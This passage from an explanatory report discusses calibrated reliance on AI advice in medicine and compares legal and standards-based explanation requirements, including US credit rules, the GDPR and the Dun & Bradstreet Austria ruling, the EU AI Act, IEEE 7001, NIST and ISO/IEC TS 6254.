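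The trust ratings that Musicco and colleagues collected illustrate the problem. Clinicians gave an average of 4.1 out of 5. The models behind the texts were right in 68% of diabetes cases and 77% of stroke cases, so it is doubtful that clinicians should trust them more. Patients gave 3.0. Musicco and colleagues see room for improvement in that rating, but a neutral rating may be more sensible than a higher one.

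The usual alternative is to *calibrate* reliance, which means helping people follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers don't fully agree on how to measure this. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) gives three definitions of excessive reliance, and they can conflict. Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion:

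| Who is right at first | Cases | Final answer matches the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 14 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |

Under one definition, reliance is excessive if people accept suggestions more often than the AI is right. A doctor who accepts 92% of suggestions from an AI that is right 80% of the time relies on it excessively by this definition. Under another definition, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. If the same doctor accepts 90% of the wrong suggestions and 92.5% of the correct ones, the reliance is not excessive by this second definition.

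The remaining definition considers only cases where the doctor and the AI disagree at first. The doctor switches to the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where only the doctor was right and in 70% of those where only the AI was right, which again counts as excessive. This definition is the most informative for judging whether an explanation helps, because it leaves out cases where the doctor had no reason to reconsider. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, lists two that cover the same cases: how often people switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and how often they keep their own when only they are right. It lists ratings of trust separately.

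This example gives some support to developers who want to increase trust. The doctor makes 76 correct diagnoses with the AI, compared with 70 alone, and would make 80 by always accepting the AI's answer. When an AI is better than the people it advises, persuading them to trust it more may improve their decisions. But the same persuasion would work just as well for a bad AI. Even here, always accepting the AI's answer would mean misdiagnosing the ten patients whom only the doctor got right, whereas a doctor who always knew which answer to choose would get 90 right.

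A team could therefore replace "oncologists trust the model" with a testable goal. For example, oncologists would adopt the AI's answer in at least 80% of cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own in at least 80% of cases where only they are right. Testing this requires many cases that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 100 ordinary cases will include only about five of these, and the oncologists may get some of them wrong too. The team can add more such cases, but oncologists who keep seeing mistakes may become more cautious than they would be at work. A single session also can't show how their reliance will change over months of use, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that this is one reason so few health studies measure it.

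## Explanation requirements in law and technical standards

Companies need to know what to tell a customer they have refused, and courts may have to decide whether a company told the customer enough. Legislators and standards bodies could help by setting a single definition of "explanation" or by stating what information particular people must receive.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and its AI Act both contain long lists of definitions, but neither list includes "explanation". Each law instead names a recipient and describes what that person or organisation must receive. US credit law works in much the same way:

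| Rule | Recipient | Content owed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Refused credit applicants | The main reasons for the refusal | Discourage discrimination and show applicants where they fell short |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to a fully automated decision | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Let them contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Instructions on its purpose, accuracy, risks and output | Let them interpret the output and use the system properly |
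| AI Act, Article 86 | People whom certain AI-assisted decisions affect badly | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Let them exercise their rights |

### Refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers lenders whether or not they use AI. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and it can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

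The official commentary on the rule requires little detail about each reason. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If the reason given is the number of bank accounts, an applicant might not be able to tell whether she has too many or too few. The lender also doesn't have to tell her what would have led to approval.

Even the main reasons can depend on the method. For lenders that use a points system, the commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons, and it allows others. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. In this made-up example, the results differ:

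| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 38 |
| Years in current job | 15 | 25 | 28 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 14 | 20 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on years in her job (10 points) when compared with people who just qualified, but on income (18 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender could put either reason first. An inspector can check whether the lender followed its chosen method, but the rule doesn't determine which method is right. The purpose of the notice favors the comparison with people who just qualified, because someone who wants to qualify next time would learn more from it.

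### What the EU's highest court required

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what someone in her position can demand under the GDPR.

A firm told a woman that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although its assessment had classed her as not creditworthy. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she should receive much more information, including the formula, the value the firm assigned to each of her characteristics, and a year's worth of scores from the same calculation, so that she could check the result.

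The EU judges began with the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use a word closer to "useful" and others one closer to "relevant" or "significant", and the judges treated these senses as complementary. They concluded that the firm had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the firm couldn't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. It might satisfy the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

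The Court of Justice of the European Union based much of this on the purpose of the right, since people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The purpose also affects which counterfactuals are useful. In the earlier loan example, the bank left the applicant's age out of its letter because she couldn't change it. But if she wants to contest the refusal as unfair, she may most need to know that the model would approve her at 35.

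The judgment leaves national courts a lot to decide, including how many changes a company must report and how it should choose them. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges found that an Austrian rule that normally denied people access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

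In 2021, Palacio and colleagues called the GDPR's right to an explanation ambiguous, with good reason. An Austrian court had ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but the EU's judges did not clarify what the firm had to explain until more than five years after that ruling.

### Deployers and affected people under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for organisations that use an AI system, called deployers, and for the people their decisions affect. Under Article 13, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any technical features that help explain the output.

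Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify how much the deployer must explain about the model itself.

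The online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the Act's right to an explanation applies even when a human makes the final decision, while the GDPR's rule covers only fully automated decisions. This difference is smaller than it sounds because the EU's highest court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

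A bank and its refused applicant would therefore receive different information about the same model. A patient might receive less than either, because a cancer detector that is a medical device normally counts as high-risk under another annex. The hospital would then get instructions under Article 13, but the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Article 13 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 13 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with this date. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

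The position of Article 86 is less clear. The legislators didn't postpone it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But they did postpone most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so applicants can't use Article 86 against it yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted it to apply later. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises companies to check the date of each obligation rather than assume a general delay.

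### IEEE 7001 and its five groups

Standards can be more specific than laws. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association, grades how much information each group of people receives about an autonomous system. The term covers chatbots and medical diagnosis software as well as robots. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists five groups with different needs, and Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, an account of the draft by people who worked on it, describe these needs in more detail:

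| Group | What the group needs |
|---|---|
| Users | A simple way to understand what the system is doing and why |
| General public and bystanders | To know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Evidence of how the maker tested the system |
| Accident investigators | A record of events and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Evidence for a court or inquiry, including how the maker managed quality and ethical risks |

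Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. The table below shows the levels for users, with examples for a robot that cares for an elderly person. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, give the wording of these levels from a late draft, which they say did not change in relevant ways before publication. The example for level 5 is invented.

| Level | What users receive | Example |
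|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | No manual |
| 1 | Accessible information about scenarios and general principles of operation | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation of the robot |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | An answer to "Why did you do that?" |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation | An answer to "What would you do if I fell down?" |
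| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A running commentary that becomes shorter as the user gets to know the robot |

A maker can skip levels for users, for example by providing the simulation but no manual. For accident investigators, each level includes those below it. Level 1 requires a recording device, and level 2 requires a time-stamped log of what the robot sensed and did. At level 3 the log must follow a standard format and include the robot's main decisions, and at level 4 it must also include the reasons for them. Level 5 adds tools for viewing the log.

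An assessor checks whether a system has the feature that a level requires. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that it complies. The maker should report the levels for every group.

In one example, a company designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It chooses levels 1 and 2 for users because the robot has only a few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. For accident investigators, it chooses level 3. The company also has to justify leaving out the higher levels. This requirement is an advantage over an ordinary list of design goals, which a team can shorten without giving a reason.

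### A definition alongside the levels

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as a transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Winfield and colleagues, who drafted the standard, wanted a workable definition because they doubt that any definition of an ethical value can be universally acceptable. In the standard, explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. This is narrower than most definitions in XAI, where engineers are a major audience.

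The definition of transparency has variables, and the levels fill in some of them. Even so, when the drafters didn't know what a group would use the information for, they found it hard to decide what to require and how to measure compliance. This is good evidence for Gomes and colleagues' approach, because the drafters needed to know the goal even though they had a reasonable definition.

There was disagreement about whether a plain log of events was enough or whether the system should interpret the events for its audience. An interpretation is easier to use, but it can introduce errors. An accident investigator might reasonably prefer the log, while a user might prefer the interpretation.

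### Whether designers can apply the levels

An assessor can easily check whether a robot has a recording device, but judging whether a company has provided "accessible information" is harder. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers, broadly defined to include engineers and product managers. Each saw one of the standard's levels 1 to 3 for users and one of two example scenarios from the standard. In one scenario, a lender wants applicants to understand their credit assessment and be able to challenge mistakes.

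Only four of the designers thought that the level they saw suited the scenario. Half thought it would under certain conditions, and about a third thought it didn't. Over half thought the levels gave too little information to put into practice. One software engineer considered whether he could tell if he had met level 1 and concluded, "Nope, can't answer that question". He also imagined a malicious colleague who had three or four reasons for refusing a loan and chose to give the most offensive one. Another participant wanted to tell applicants how to improve their credit score, which none of the three levels explicitly requires.

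The scale doesn't match how difficult designers expect each level to be. In a survey by the same team, half of those who answered considered level 2 difficult to provide, compared with about 35% for level 3 and 39% for level 4.

These results are weak evidence about how trained assessors would use the standard. Most of the people interviewed worked at small companies, 18 of the 22 didn't use standards for this kind of design, and they saw only short descriptions of the levels. But the standard is partly for designers, and IEEE (2022) explicitly excludes advice on how to build transparency into a system.

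### The NIST principles and ISO/IEC TS 6254

NIST, the US standards institute, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The principles are voluntary and apply to any AI system:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output or how it works.
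- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it is meant for and when it is confident enough in its output.

For example, a system that identifies birds should not name a species when someone gives it a picture of an apple.

NIST's principle of explanation comes close to a single definition, but it is very broad because evidence or reasons of any quality count. The principles of meaningfulness and accuracy cover their quality. NIST therefore treats a false explanation as a bad explanation, whereas IEEE 7001 doesn't count false information as transparency at all. NIST doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose of an explanation, which might be to help a user or to satisfy a regulator, and it doesn't set a minimum score.

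ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 document from two international standards bodies, starts with the explainability objectives of groups such as industry, policymakers and end users. It describes methods that can meet those objectives and gives guidance on when each method is suitable during a system's life. This resembles the procedure that Gomes and colleagues recommend. ISO/IEC 22989, from the same bodies, supplies a common vocabulary and has a single definition of explainability: an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand.

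TS 6254 is a technical specification, a type of document ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or when experts have not yet agreed on a full international standard but may do so later. Companies can use it now, and *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a guide from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, already lists it with IEEE 7001 among the standards to consider.

### Would a standard definition make the rules easier to test?

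Explanation requirements differ by recipient, which favours a list of design goals over a single definition. The AI Act has separate rules for deployers and affected people, IEEE 7001 has a separate scale for each of five groups, and Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats the needs of novices and experts separately. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* focuses on people who want to challenge an outcome, and says AI systems can achieve explainability in different ways depending on the context.

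Several of the rules also require explanations to be faithful. US lenders must give reasons they actually considered, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the principles it actually applied. IEEE 7001 requires honest information, and NIST requires accurate explanations. Faithfulness therefore seems to matter for very different recipients, which favours a definition with variables and a few fixed conditions. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't mention accuracy, but a court would be unlikely to accept a false explanation as "meaningful".

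The main argument for a standard definition is that explanation requirements are vaguely worded. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and co-authors, who found the AI Act too abstract to provide specific metrics for explainability. They also cite Langer and co-authors, who suggest that a parametrised definition could help identify measurable aspects of explainability. Regulators who used such a definition would at least ask every company the same questions about audience, context and purpose.

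A definition of this kind would have done little to settle the Dun & Bradstreet case, however. Leue and colleagues' basic definition requires an explanation to contribute to someone's understanding. A court unsure whether the firm's information was "meaningful" would instead have to decide whether it contributed to the customer's understanding, which is just as hard. The judges' specific ruling that a complex formula is not enough is easier to apply.

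Authorities could also require companies to test their explanations on people, as the bank does in the loan example. But a test for credit letters would be of little use in a hospital.

IEEE 7001 was written in the hope that others would develop more specialised standards from it, for fields such as health care and autonomous vehicles. These would keep its general definitions and make its requirements more precise. A version for lending could keep the requirement that information be honest and add a test with applicants who were refused loans.
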